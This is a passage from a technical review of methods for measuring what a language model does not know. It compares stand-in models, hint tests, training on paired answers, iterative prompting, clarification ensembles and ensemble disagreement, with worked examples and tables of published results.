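Testing on new articles reduces memorisation, but it also makes it more common for the text to depend on facts missing from both models' training data. Suppose a Wikipedia article is created in 2023 because its subject has just won an election. Neither LLaMA 7B nor LLaMA 65B could have learned the result, so both are unsure of it and the position is likely to count as "aleatoric-like". The best test material would be new writing about old subjects, which is harder to collect than new articles.

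Another safeguard is to require a second stand-in, from a different developer, to be confident as well. Models of similar size differ a lot in how much of a given book they have memorised. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for DeepSeek's 67B model. This check would fail on famous passages, though, such as the well-known quotations from Toni Morrison's *Beloved* that the seven largest models in the study had all memorised.

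### Patterns that only look random

When the larger model is confident about a choice that seems open, it may have found a pattern that people overlook rather than memorised the text. For example, computers usually produce "random" numbers with a fixed formula, so the generator's internal state fully determines the next number.

*(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) shows that small models with the same basic design as language models can learn a simple class of these generators. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) extends the result to a harder class, which many programs use. Given enough of a sequence, the models predicted the next number with over 90% accuracy, including for generator settings not seen in training. The sequence length they needed grew with the square root of the number of possible internal states.

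If a program with a weak random number generator shuffled the pack, a long enough log of dealt cards could make the next suit predictable. A stand-in that predicted it would correctly label the target's even split as a gap in knowledge, although a human reader would call it chance. The models in these experiments were trained specifically on number sequences, so a general language model may not have the same ability. But the experiments do show that human judgement is not a safe way to correct the labels. A better check is to test the stand-in on newly generated sequences of the same kind, because it can predict those only if it has learned a real pattern rather than memorised a sequence.

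### Different data, dates and tokens

The stand-in may also differ from the target because it learned from other sources. Suppose a target trained mostly on American text gives "color" 90% and "colour" 10%, while a stand-in trained mostly on British text does the reverse. KL(r||q) is then 2.5 bits. If American documents use the two spellings in the target's proportions, the whole measured gap is an error for an American document. For a British document there is a real gap, but it concerns spelling conventions rather than facts about the world.

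Ahdritz and colleagues largely avoided this problem by pairing models with the same training data, at the risk of more shared gaps in knowledge. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues took the opposite risk by pairing Pythia with MPT-30B as the larger model. Neither choice is clearly better, so it would be sensible to try both and check which positions keep the same label.

Training dates cause a similar problem. A stand-in trained two years after the target will have learned about events too recent to be in the target's training data. The resulting difference in their predictions does reflect information the target lacks, but it isn't evidence of what a larger model trained at the same time as the target would predict. On older documents, the newer model may be the wrong one, for example if it predicts "X" where an article from 2019 has "Twitter".

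Choosing models with the same official cutoff date only partly solves this. *Dated Data* describes RedPajama 7B, a model whose training data included a recent copy of Wikipedia. But over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in that data were older versions from web crawls, and the model best predicted versions from around mid-2019. Two models with the same official cutoff can therefore have learned about different periods.

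Different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, can make two models' entropies differ even when the models assign the same probabilities to the same text. Suppose both give Finland and France 50% each. If the target has a single token for each country, its entropy at the start of the word is 1 bit. If the stand-in predicts one character at a time, it gives "F" a probability of 100%, so its entropy there is zero, and the 1 bit of uncertainty only appears at the second character. Comparing the two entropies at the start of the word would wrongly suggest that the stand-in could predict the country.

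Although the entropy method can run on models with different vocabularies, their uncertainties can only be compared fairly over the same stretch of text. One solution is to add up each model's uncertainty over the whole word. Measuring loss per byte, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did, also puts models with different tokens on the same scale, but it depends on which word the text happens to contain.

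### Wording and meaning

All these comparisons treat a change of phrasing like a change of fact. Suppose that after the lake prompt, the target gives "Sweden" 40%, "Norway" 20% and "southern" 40%, and that after "southern" it would still give Sweden twice the probability of Norway. Its entropy at the first token is 1.52 bits, of which 0.97 come from whether to write "southern" and 0.55 from doubt about the country. A stand-in that is certain of Sweden but uses "southern" just as often has an entropy of 0.97 bits. This is far above the 0.2-bit limit, so the labelling procedure would miss the target's gap even if the entropy band included this position.

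Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore such mixtures, but note that one can often find a single token that determines the model's answer. Here, that would be the token after "southern", where only the country is still undecided. But if the author wrote "Sweden" straight away, without "southern", the same token determines both the wording and the country.

Grouping answers by meaning, as Kuhn and colleagues did, separates differences in meaning from differences in wording. They used a smaller model to put two answers in the same group if each implied the other, given the question. They compared the smaller model's judgements with 300 of their own, made by hand, and it matched them 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a supplied text.

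Since each answer belongs to one group, the entropy divides exactly:

entropy of answers = entropy of meanings + average entropy of the wording within a meaning.

In their example with "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", about 0.6 of the 0.94 nats come from wording. The KL divergence divides in the same way, with the average taken over the stand-in's probabilities:

KL over answers = KL over meanings + average KL of the wording within a meaning.

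Suppose the target gives "Paris" and "It's Paris" 50% each, while the stand-in gives them 99% and 1%. The gap over answers is 0.92 bits, as in the memorisation example, but the gap over meanings is zero because both answers mean the same thing. Grouping answers by meaning can therefore remove false gaps that come from memorised phrases or different writing habits. It does not reveal ignorance that both models share. If both give Sweden and Norway 50% each, the gap over meanings is also zero.

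Grouping answers by meaning has problems too. If the question is which country a lake is in, "in Sweden" and "in southern Sweden" are both correct, but the two-way test would separate them because only the longer answer implies the other. Grouping also doesn't remove the entropy that comes from choosing between correct answers with different meanings. A model that names each faction in the English Civil War half the time has two groups and one bit of entropy, even if it knows both factions.

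The 2026 conference paper *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* argues that grouping a model's answers, like similar methods, measures how consistent the answers are, not whether they are correct. If a model always gives the same wrong answer, its answers form a single group and the entropy is zero. Comparing its groups with the larger model's could expose the error, provided the larger model doesn't make the same one.

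Each model has to write its own answers before anyone can group them. This suits short questions, where the question determines which differences between answers matter. A human-written article has no such question, and a sampled continuation may contain several claims, only some of which agree with another continuation.

### What changes with a larger stand-in

A larger stand-in has fewer gaps in its knowledge, so fewer cases are wrongly labelled "aleatoric-like". But Ahdritz and colleagues point out that it has probably also memorised more text, which causes more cases to be wrongly labelled "epistemic-like".

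They argue that a small model cannot possibly predict which passages a larger one has memorised. This is a little too strong, because memorisation is more common for famous texts and a small model may recognise that a text is famous. Larger models also don't memorise every passage better than smaller ones. For one quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, LLaMA 30B was more likely than LLaMA 65B to reproduce the exact continuation.

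A smaller stand-in can also make the task look easier. Its predictions are closer to the target's, so the target's own entropy better predicts the stand-in's entropy. If the two were the same model, the target's entropy would match the stand-in's exactly, and the labels would contain no information about what knowledge the target lacks.

The choice between LLaMA 30B and 65B made little difference to the probes' scores. Ahdritz and colleagues suggest that the 30B model may already contain enough knowledge for this purpose, though the opposing effects could also have cancelled out.

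This comparison was unlikely to reveal much. The 65B model is only about twice as large as the 30B model, and at the rate of improvement fitted to Qwen2.5, doubling a model's size removes only 14% of its reducible loss. In addition, AUROC measures how well a probe predicts the labels, whether or not they are right. If the 65B model corrected many of the 30B model's labels and a probe predicted the new labels equally well, the score would stay the same.

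## Can one model separate the two kinds of uncertainty without a larger one?

A larger model used as a stand-in for the true probabilities has its own errors, and for the strongest models no larger model exists. Several methods try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty without one. Most add text to the model's prompt, often a possible answer, and measure how much its prediction changes.

### Giving the model a hint

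Ahdritz and colleagues call their version the In-Context Learning Test. It is a hint test: each prompt contains a candidate answer, and the question is whether the model adopts it. For the prompt "Vänern is the largest lake in", the steps are:

1. Run the model and take its most likely next tokens, such as "Sweden", "Norway" and "Finland".
2. For each candidate, build a new prompt from a marker that opens a document, the original prompt, the candidate, a second opening marker and the original prompt again.
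3. Run the model on each new prompt and compute the entropy of its next prediction.
4. Record the lowest of these entropies. A low value counts as a sign of missing knowledge.

A model that doesn't know where Vänern is should treat the first document as evidence and predict the same country in the second. A wrong hint should work as well as a right one, because the model cannot tell them apart. But after "Vänern is", the word "located" in one document is little evidence of how another will continue, so the prediction should stay spread out. The marker between the two copies makes the hint look like a separate source. Ahdritz and colleagues reason that a fact the model lacks would appear in several documents, so the hint imitates training on one more document.

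To check that a language model can behave this way, they trained one with about 100 million parameters on artificial questions made of bits. The first bit gave the type of question, the next bits identified the question, and the answer was a single bit. For one type, they drew each answer at random once and then reused it. For the other, they drew a new answer every time the question appeared. The prompts included other questions with their answers, and sometimes the target question with an answer, so the model could learn when copying an earlier answer helped.

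In the two examples shown, the model first gave each answer a probability of about 50%. When the prompt already included the question and an answer, the model adopted that answer, even a wrong one, for the question with a fixed answer, but kept its even split for the other question. So this kind of network can learn to use hints selectively. But the training made this easy, since one bit revealed the type of question, and questions were repeated with fresh answers, which doesn't happen in ordinary text.

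### Results on real text

The hint test needs no training or labels, but Ahdritz and colleagues still needed a larger model to score it. They used the same kind of balanced Wikipedia data as for the probes, with a gap between the classes. The table lists AUROCs.

| Target and stand-in | Target's entropy (bits) | Target's own entropy as predictor | Hint test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, 30B | 2 to 3 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
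| LLaMA 7B, 30B | 3 to 4 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| LLaMA 7B, 65B | 2 to 3 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| LLaMA 7B, 65B | 3 to 4 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| LLaMA 30B, 65B | 2 to 3 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The test beat the model's own entropy in every row but scored well below the probes, which reached 0.93 or 0.94 for LLaMA 7B. It scored lowest on the strongest target, LLaMA 30B. This is discouraging because Ahdritz and colleagues suggest running the test on the large model itself, to find gaps in its knowledge before it supplies labels for a smaller one. However, the labels in that row are probably the worst in the table, because LLaMA 65B is only about twice the size of LLaMA 30B and shares many of its gaps.

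Some of the hint test's apparent errors are errors in the labels. For Anastas Ngjela's date of death, the test correctly indicated missing knowledge, but this counts as a mistake because LLaMA 30B lacked that knowledge too. Ahdritz and colleagues say that the test often fails where the larger model lacks knowledge. Other failures look real, such as one in the article about the Anhalt election, where LLaMA 30B was confident of the next token but the test did not indicate missing knowledge.

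The score depends on how the prompt is written. In a separate run with LLaMA 7B and 30B, the score was 0.68 with the opening marker between the two copies, 0.62 with a closing marker instead, and 0.56 with no marker, which is no better than the model's own entropy. Using only the most likely candidate gave 0.65, and letting the model finish the sentence after each candidate gave 0.70.

Replacing the candidates with ten random tokens still gave 0.61. This fits the explanation poorly, since a random token is rarely a believable answer and a model that lacks a fact should be unlikely to adopt such a token. The lowest entropy measures how narrow the model's prediction became, not whether the model repeated the hint, and including the prompt twice may be enough to narrow the prediction.

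The test failed on Pythia. With targets of 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters and the 12B model as the stand-in, it scored 0.53 to 0.54, while the targets' own entropy scored 0.54 to 0.60. The Pythia models tended to repeat the hint regardless of the prompt. Ahdritz and colleagues suspect this is because LLaMA's training data has different markers for the beginning and end of a document, while Pythia's has only an end marker, but they did not establish the cause.

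Repeating the hint may also be a sensible prediction. Most long passages that recur are copies, so a good predictor should expect the same continuation even where the first writer could have continued differently. The hint test works only if the model treats the second copy as written by someone else who happened to start the same way, and ordinary training data includes few such cases.

The hint test also requires a lot of computation. To check every position in a 1,000-token document, with ten candidates at each, the small model has to process about five million tokens, because it processes the repeated text again for every candidate. A larger model could score the whole document in one pass over 1,000 tokens. The hint test therefore makes most sense when no larger model is available, or for checking a few selected positions.

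### Training on two independent answers

Johnson and colleagues use the training data to make sure that the hint is independent. Each example has a question and two responses that different people could have given without seeing each other's. The model learns to predict the first response from the question, and the second from the question and the first response. Training minimises ordinary log loss on both predictions.

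If the model predicts the true distribution p, seeing the first response cannot improve its prediction of the second. The two responses are independent once the question is fixed, so p(y₂|x, y₁) = p(y₂|x), and any change in the prediction would raise the expected loss. The first response helps only if the model cannot tell apart questions that have different true distributions, because the response is then a clue to which question it was given. Johnson and colleagues compare a model that uses this clue to a student who peeks at a neighbour's paper, which an expert has no need to do.

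Suppose a model cannot distinguish coins that land heads 90% of the time from an equal number that land heads 10% of the time. Its first prediction is 50%. After one head, the coin is probably of the first kind, and the chance of a second head is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. For a coin the model knows to be fair, the prediction stays at 50%. The change measures the error in the first prediction:

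V(y|x) = q₁(y|x) × (q₂(y|y, x) − q₁(y|x)),

where q₁ is the first prediction and q₂(y|y, x) is the probability of y as the second response when the first was also y. For the coins, V is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16. The true probabilities are 40 percentage points away from the prediction, and 0.4² is also 0.16.

Across the questions the model fails to tell apart, the probability that both responses are y is the average of p(y)². Subtracting q₁(y)², the square of the average, leaves the variance of p(y) around the prediction. Johnson and colleagues prove that V equals the expected squared error whenever the model is calibrated on pairs, and that the true probability differs from the prediction by more than √(V/β) in at most a share β of cases. For example, if V is 0.0005, at least 95% of such predictions are within 10 percentage points of the truth.

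For long responses, a ratio is more useful:

C(y|x) = q₁(y|x) / q₂(y|y, x).

If a response has a low probability only because there are many ways to word it, it remains improbable after the model has seen it once, so the ratio stays near 1. If its probability is low because the model lacks the fact, seeing the response raises its probability a lot and the ratio falls. For a calibrated model, the share of responses that the true distribution would never produce is at most 1 minus the average of C.

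Johnson and colleagues tested this on their requests about the digits of π, using a model with 19 million parameters that had not learned the 2,506th digit. The model gave the statement that the digit is "spelled S E V E N" a probability of 0.2%, which rose to 2.4% after the model had seen the same statement as a first response, so C was 0.09. For "That's an even number", the probability rose from 2.5% to 4.8%, so C was 0.53. Both values of C are about right for a model that doesn't know the digit, since one digit in ten is seven and half are even. For "Sure, that's six", C was 0.25, which is too high.

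Over the first 3,000 digits, the rate of false statements was usually a little below the limit that C predicted. But the model was occasionally badly calibrated on pairs, and C was then above 1, sometimes above 10,000 when the sampled statement was malformed. Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend rejecting responses whose C is far from 1 in either direction. This filter removed false statements at least as well as filters based on the response's probability or on grouping answers by meaning.

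Another test of the method used photographs that had each been labelled by more than 50 people, so the share of people who chose each label was a good estimate of the true distribution. A harder version added classes and scrambled the middle of each picture. The table compares each method's estimated squared error with its actual squared error, both summed over the classes.

| | Original photographs: estimated / actual | Harder version: estimated / actual |
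|---|---|---|
| Best network trained on pairs | 0.054 / 0.052 | 0.153 / 0.150 |
| Eight separately trained networks, from their disagreement | 0.014 / 0.053 | 0.014 / 0.148 |

The actual error nearly tripled. The network trained on pairs tracked the increase almost exactly, while the disagreement among the eight networks did not change.

### What pairs can measure, and why text has few of them

Pairs are useful even for a model that never trained on them. Take a yes-or-no question, count a yes as 1 and a no as 0, and let q be the model's probability of a yes. With one answer, the average squared error is

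average of (y − q)² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²,

which mixes the randomness of the answer with the model's mistake. With two independent answers,

average of (y₁ − q)(y₂ − q) = (p − q)²,

and the randomness disappears. Averaged over many questions, this gives the model's mean squared error without any assumption about p. Johnson and colleagues turn the idea into confidence intervals for the true probabilities, so the impossibility results for data with one answer per input no longer apply. A set of such pairs could test a stand-in model too.

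*Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) extends training on pairs to numerical predictions and proves that the method fails if the same answer is used for both halves of each pair. The model then learns to always copy the first answer, so the method's estimate of missing knowledge equals the total uncertainty.

Ordinary prose has only one continuation of each passage. Researchers could ask two people to continue the same paragraph, but this would be expensive, and the result would reflect how those two people write rather than the population of texts. Sampling both continuations from a larger model would be cheap, but it would again require assuming that the larger model's probabilities are the true ones.

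Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that paired responses may not exist for every dataset. They hope instead to collect pairs for fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a trained model to a task. This seems feasible for questions and instructions, because two people can easily respond to the same request. Their language experiment used artificial sentences and a very small model, so it doesn't show how well a large model would be calibrated on pairs of long answers.

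### Asking the model again after its own answer

Iterative prompting, which Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the same idea to models that were not trained on pairs. As Sharma and David (2025) describe it in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, the model answers a question several times, then answers it again in new prompts that each include one of those answers. If the second answer depends heavily on the first, the model is using its own guess as new information.

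Mutual information measures the dependence:

I = Σ q(y₁) q(y₂|y₁) log [q(y₂|y₁) / q̄(y₂)], where q̄(y₂) = Σ q(y₁) q(y₂|y₁).

The first sum runs over all pairs of answers and the second over all first answers, so q̄ is the average prediction for the second answer. Suppose the model gives 25% to each of four countries after the lake prompt. If it then gives 100% to whichever country is in the prompt, I is 2 bits, the same as its true knowledge gap. If it gives that country 70% and the others 10% each, I is 0.64 bits. For the four card suits, the earlier card should not change the model's prediction, so I should be zero.

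The argument for calling this a lower bound takes one line. Assume that true answers are independent, so that the true probability of a pair is p(y₁)p(y₂). Writing q₁ for the model's distribution over first answers, the divergence of the model's pairs from the true pairs is

KL(model's pairs || true pairs) = I + KL(q₁||p) + KL(q̄||p).

The last two terms cannot be negative, so the divergence is at least I. If the model's answers depend on each other, its distribution over pairs must be wrong by at least I, whatever the true distribution is.

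The divergence in this bound weights errors by the model's probabilities, KL(q||p), whereas epistemic uncertainty is usually defined using the true ones, KL(p||q). The divergence is also measured over the pair of answers, so it includes any mistake that the second prompt causes. A model like Pythia, which repeats whatever is in its context, could have a perfect first prediction and still have a high I. The bound therefore limits the error on the original question only if the model uses the earlier answer sensibly.

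People's answers can also fail to be independent. If a prompt shows "Royalists" as an answer to "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" and then repeats the question, many people would say "Parliamentarians" to avoid repeating the first answer. A model that imitates them has a high I even though it has learned both answers. The prompt has to make clear that repeating the answer is fine.

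A low value of I proves little about the size of the model's error, because a lower bound of zero is compatible with any error. If a model always names Norway, its second answer cannot depend on its first, so I is zero whether or not Norway is correct. If the model gives each country 25% and ignores the answer in its prompt, I is also zero, but the true gap is 2 bits.

*On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation* (Wang and Holmes, 2024) defines epistemic uncertainty as the expected reduction in a model's loss from seeing further examples. When the loss is log loss and the only further example is one answer to the same question, this reduction is the mutual information. They treat the hint test and training on pairs as special cases of this measure.

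Their account also explains why one further answer is often not enough. For the coins that land heads 90% or 10% of the time, one toss lowers the entropy of the next prediction by 0.32 bits, from 1 to 0.68, while knowing which kind of coin it is would lower it by 0.53. The lower bound is exact when a single answer settles the matter, as with the lake, or when no number of answers would help, as with the cards. All this assumes that the model learns from its prompt roughly as a Bayesian statistician would. Wang and Holmes cite evidence from artificial numerical data that this holds only for a small number of added examples.

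### A test on programming problems

Sharma and David tried iterative prompting on 831 competition problems from LiveCodeBench. They generated five programs per problem with GPT-3.5, grouped the programs that behaved identically, and compared each uncertainty score with the share of tests that the top program passed. A useful score should have a strongly negative correlation with that share. For mutual information, the correlation was −0.22 on easy problems and −0.24 on medium ones. For their entropy score, which does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty, the correlations were −0.56 and −0.52.

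They suggest that mutual information added little because the problems were unambiguous. This makes sense, since a clear problem has one correct behaviour, so entropy across the grouped programs already measures what the model doesn't know. Mutual information requires a second round of prompting, which adds noise.

The size of the difference is less certain. The paper's entropy formula adds up the logarithms without weighting them by the probabilities, so it largely reflects how many different behaviours the five programs have. In one worked example, with probabilities of 99.95%, 0.04% and 0.01%, the formula gives 7.4, although ordinary entropy is close to zero. Another example gives a mutual information of 2.18 nats for three groups, although the maximum is about 1.10. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against iterative prompting, and it provides no evidence about questions with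 several right answers, where separating the two kinds of uncertainty should matter most.

### Making the question clearer

Instead of adding a possible answer, one can add what the question leaves out. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, use the example "Who is the president of this country?" A language model writes several clarifications, such as a note that the country is the United States, and the model being measured answers each clarified version. They then divide the entropy of all the answers together:

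entropy of pooled answers = disagreement between clarified versions + average entropy within a version.

Suppose a question about "the president" could mean the president of the United States or of France. If the model puts all its probability on one name for each country, the pooled entropy is 1 bit, all of it from disagreement between the answers to the two versions. If it splits its probability evenly between two names for each country, the pooled entropy is 2 bits, one from the ambiguous question and one from the model's uncertainty about who each president is.

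In the hint test, if adding an answer to the prompt changes the model's prediction, the model probably didn't know that answer. Hou and colleagues clarify the question instead. If that changes the prediction, the original question was ambiguous and no amount of knowledge would have settled it, so they count disagreement between the clarified versions as aleatoric.

Hou and colleagues tested whether this disagreement identified ambiguous inputs, using GPT-3.5 to produce the answers. On 200 questions from AmbigQA, where people have marked the ambiguous questions, the AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.55 for the entropy of answers to the original question. On instructions they had deliberately made ambiguous, it was 0.81, compared with 0.66. With the datasets' own clarifications instead of generated ones, the AUROC for disagreement rose to 0.90 on AmbigQA and 0.97 on the instructions.

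The hard part is finding the right clarifications. Many ambiguities in AmbigQA only become apparent after reading a Wikipedia page or two, and a model that doesn't know about a second film with the same title won't ask which one the user means. This gap in knowledge makes the question look clearer than it is. For the 0.72 result, GPT-4 wrote the clarifications, so a stronger model was still involved. A small Llama model trained on AmbigQA's own examples reached 0.67.

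The method also assumes that ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. Hou and colleagues acknowledge this and focus on measuring ambiguity, because the remaining term is not epistemic uncertainty in the usual sense. For example, the question about the English Civil War is clear but has two right answers, so a model that gives each one half the time would seem to lack knowledge under this method. Most open choices in running text are of this kind. "Vänern is" could continue in many ways, and a clarification could settle the next word only by specifying what the writer is about to write.

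### The same model as its own stand-in

Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, use the same model with a better prompt as the stand-in. They replace p in KL(p||q) with the model's own distribution under an ideal prompt, which is the single piece of text that would bring its predictions closest to the truth on average if placed before every input.

Nobody can find this prompt. The number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length, and comparing them would require the true distribution. Bakman and colleagues instead derive a limit on the divergence. The two versions of the model have the same weights, so their predictions can differ only through the activations h in the last layer:

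KL(ideal prompt || actual prompt) ≤ 2‖W‖ × ‖h\* − h‖,

where h\* is the activation vector under the ideal prompt and W is the matrix that turns activations into scores for each token. This is an upper limit, so a large distance doesn't prove a large divergence. The activations can differ in ways that hardly affect the next token.

Since h\* is also unknown, they guess which differences matter. For questions about a supplied text, they choose three: whether the model relies on the text, understands it, and is honest. They estimate a direction in the activations for each one by comparing pairs of prompts. For reliance, one prompt tells the model to look at the text and the other tells it to use its own knowledge. For honesty, one tells it to be honest and the other tells it to be a liar. For understanding, one version of the text has the correct answer added at the end, which resembles a hint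 test where the hint is always right.

The final score is a weighted sum of the three measurements. Bakman and colleagues fit the weights to 256 answers labelled as right or wrong, which makes the method a small probe trained to detect errors. The theory explains why distances between activations might matter, but the score doesn't estimate the divergence in bits.

Bakman and colleagues tested the method with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of reading questions, against up to 11 other methods. It had the highest AUROC in four of the nine combinations of model and question set, including 0.78 for Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, where the next best method scored 0.73. It did worst with Mistral 7B on questions about long stories, scoring 0.65 against 0.76 for the best method. They attribute this to stories longer than Mistral can process. They scored every method by how well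 it predicted wrong answers, so these results don't show whether their method can distinguish a knowledge gap from an open choice.

This approach suits reading-comprehension questions because the prompt already contains the necessary facts, and better instructions may lead the model to use them. It is much less suitable for questions that require the model to recall facts. Bakman and colleagues support their approximation with a proof that some network can compute any computable function if given the right prompt, but the proof does not show that any particular trained model can. If a model never learned where Vänern is, better instructions will not help it answer unless they name the country. One fixed prompt cannot contain every missing fact, so the stand-in will lack most of the facts that the model lacks.

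## Does disagreement among several models reveal what one of them does not know?

Two models that lack the same fact may guess differently. If two models assign different probabilities to the same next token, at least one of them must be wrong. This is the idea behind an ensemble, a group of models that all receive the same text. Researchers usually make one by training the same design several times with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and often the order of the training data.

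Agreement is much weaker evidence than disagreement, because models trained on similar text tend to lack the same facts.

### What pooling can and cannot show

Suppose we combine S models into one by averaging their log probabilities for each token and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The ensemble's spread is the log loss this saves, meaning the members' average loss minus the loss of the pooled model. Every loss contains the same floor, so subtracting it gives

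members' average reducible loss = spread + pooled model's reducible loss.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the first term on the right visible and the second invisible. The spread is visible because it depends only on the models' predictions. At a single context it equals

spread = −log Z, with Z = Σ (q₁(y) × … × q<sub>S</sub>(y))<sup>1/S</sup>,

where the sum runs over all tokens y. The formula uses neither the true distribution p nor the token the author wrote. Since the pooled model's reducible loss cannot be negative, the spread is a lower bound on the members' average KL divergence from p. This bound holds at every context, whereas the difference between a target's loss and a stand-in's is only a bound on average.

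In this example, two models divide their probability between two answers to the lake prompt. The first model gives Sweden 90% and Norway 10%, and the second does the reverse. For each country √(0.9 × 0.1) is 0.3, so Z is 0.6, the pooled prediction is 50% each, and the spread is 0.74 bits. The right answer is Sweden, so the models' losses are 0.15 and 3.32 bits, or 1.74 on average, and the pooled model's loss is 1 bit. Disagreement therefore accounts for 0.74 bits of the average loss. The table compares this with three other cases, giving all losses in bits.

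| Members' predictions | True distribution | Members' average reducible loss | Spread (visible) | Pooled model's reducible loss (invisible) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 and 10/90 | 100/0 (the lake) | 1.74 | 0.74 | 1 |
| 90/10 and 10/90 | 50/50 (a card's colour) | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Both 50/50 | 100/0 (the lake) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both 3/97 | 100/0 (the lake) | 5.06 | 0 | 5.06 |

The spread is the same in the first two rows, but it makes up less than half of the gap for the lake and all of the gap for the card. In the last row, both models are confidently wrong in the same way, so the spread is zero.

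The spread also equals the average KL divergence from the pooled prediction to the members' predictions. Measuring the spread therefore applies the stand-in method with the pooled model as the stand-in r. Like any use of that method, it misses gaps that the stand-in shares with the target.

A more common measure of disagreement, BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), takes the entropy of the members' average prediction and subtracts the average of their own entropies. Many researchers call this difference epistemic uncertainty and the members' average entropy aleatoric uncertainty. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues object that the members' entropy includes any ignorance they share. In the third row of the table, BALD is zero and the whole bit of uncertainty counts as aleatoric, although it exists only because the models don't know where the lake is.

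Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which more training data of the same kind never helps. Every training example is a fair coin toss, and the test question has a fixed yes-or-no answer unrelated to the tosses. A model's uncertainty about the answer stays at one bit after any number of tosses, but a single example of the right kind would remove it. Text has similar cases, such as the result of an election held after the training data ends. Young proves that if training reliably finds the best prediction from the available data, disagreement among ensemble members shrinks to zero while the one bit of uncertainty remains. The case also shows that defining epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty that more data would remove" is incomplete, because the definition doesn't specify which data.

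### How much of the gap is visible?

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured spread in 72 ensembles of public models and in ensembles of their own character-level models, all on the recent web text described earlier. Their main comparisons for Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi used models that differed only in their random seeds, six to ten per size for Pythia and three per size for the others. Qwen has no such repeated runs, so they paired Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models of similar size. These also differ in training data and methods, which probably makes them disagree more.

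Larger ensembles have more spread, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues multiplied each value by S/(S − 1), where S is the number of models, to estimate the spread of a very large ensemble. The correction is accurate only when the models' predictions are close together. For the card's colour it would give 1.47 bits, twice the real gap, so corrected values are estimates rather than lower bounds.

Spread fell by 37% as models grew, from 0.047 nats per byte for the smallest Pythia models to 0.030 for those with 405 million parameters. With the floor at 0.317 nats per byte, the models' average reducible loss fell faster, by 55%, so the share of it visible as spread rose from about 8% to 11%.

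Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted separate power laws to the visible and invisible parts and extrapolated them to a trillion parameters. A larger exponent means that a part shrinks faster as models grow.

| Ensembles | Largest size in the fit (billions of parameters) | Exponent, visible part | Exponent, invisible part | Projected visible share at a trillion parameters (range over plausible floors) |
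|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.4 | 0.200 | 0.285 | 19% (12–23%) |
| DataDecide C4 | 1.3 | 0.162 | 0.240 | 17% (10–20%) |
| DataDecide Dolma | 1.3 | 0.152 | 0.256 | 19% (11–23%) |
| Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 | 14.8 | 0.118 | 0.276 | 33% (17–42%) |
| Delphi | 9.7 | 0.200 | 0.326 | 20% (11–25%) |
| Character-level | 0.17 | 0.082 | 0.170 | 13% (11–14%) |

With the Qwen exponents, a tenfold increase in model size reduces the spread among models by 24% and the part of the reducible loss that the spread doesn't reveal by 47%. But even at a trillion parameters, that hidden part is still projected to be between two thirds and seven eighths of the reducible loss.

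These are long extrapolations, by a factor of about 70 for Qwen and nearly 6,000 for the character-level models. The exponents also depend on which models are included in the fit. The Pythia row leaves out the two smallest sizes, and including them lowers the exponent for spread from 0.200 to 0.138. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tried a single power law for the whole reducible loss, which predicted the measured losses about as well. But if spread keeps falling more slowly than the reducible loss, the visible share would eventually pass 100%, so the power laws for spread and reducible loss cannot both hold at every size.

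The spread doesn't depend on the floor, but a lower floor means more reducible loss, so the spread makes up a smaller share of it. If the floor were zero, that share would fall with model size in all the public families instead of rising. The direction changes at a floor between 0.144 and 0.204 nats per byte, depending on the family, well below the plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that the share rises with model size, but not by how much.

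Some of the spread persists because some tokens remain hard to predict. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues sorted positions into six groups by the entropy of OLMo-7B's predictions and followed the same positions across Pythia sizes. Spread fell quickly where OLMo-7B was confident and slowly where it was not. For the Qwen pairs, spread changed only slightly as the context grew from 16 tokens to over 32,000. Unfamiliar material had a larger effect. On music notation, chemical formulas, chess games and formal proofs, the spread could be several times as high as on web text.

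### Predicting the gap at one context

An ensemble that reveals only a tenth of the average gap could still show where the gap is largest. To test this, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a larger stand-in to compute e(x), the members' average KL(r||q) at each context x. They tried to predict e(x) from the ensemble's spread and from one member's entropy, each with a straight-line fit, and from one member's activations, with a linear probe adapted from the method of Ahdritz and colleagues.

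They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse. The table shows results for the largest models in each public family on 1,280 contexts held back for testing.

| Family (largest size tested) | Spread | Entropy | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (410 million) | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| DataDecide (598 million) | 0.27 | 0.13 | −0.08 |
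| Qwen (14 billion) | 0.54 | 0.10 | −1.35 |
| Delphi (9.7 billion) | 0.35 | 0.12 | −1.59 |

Spread did best in every row, although outside the Qwen family it left about two thirds or more of the variation unexplained.

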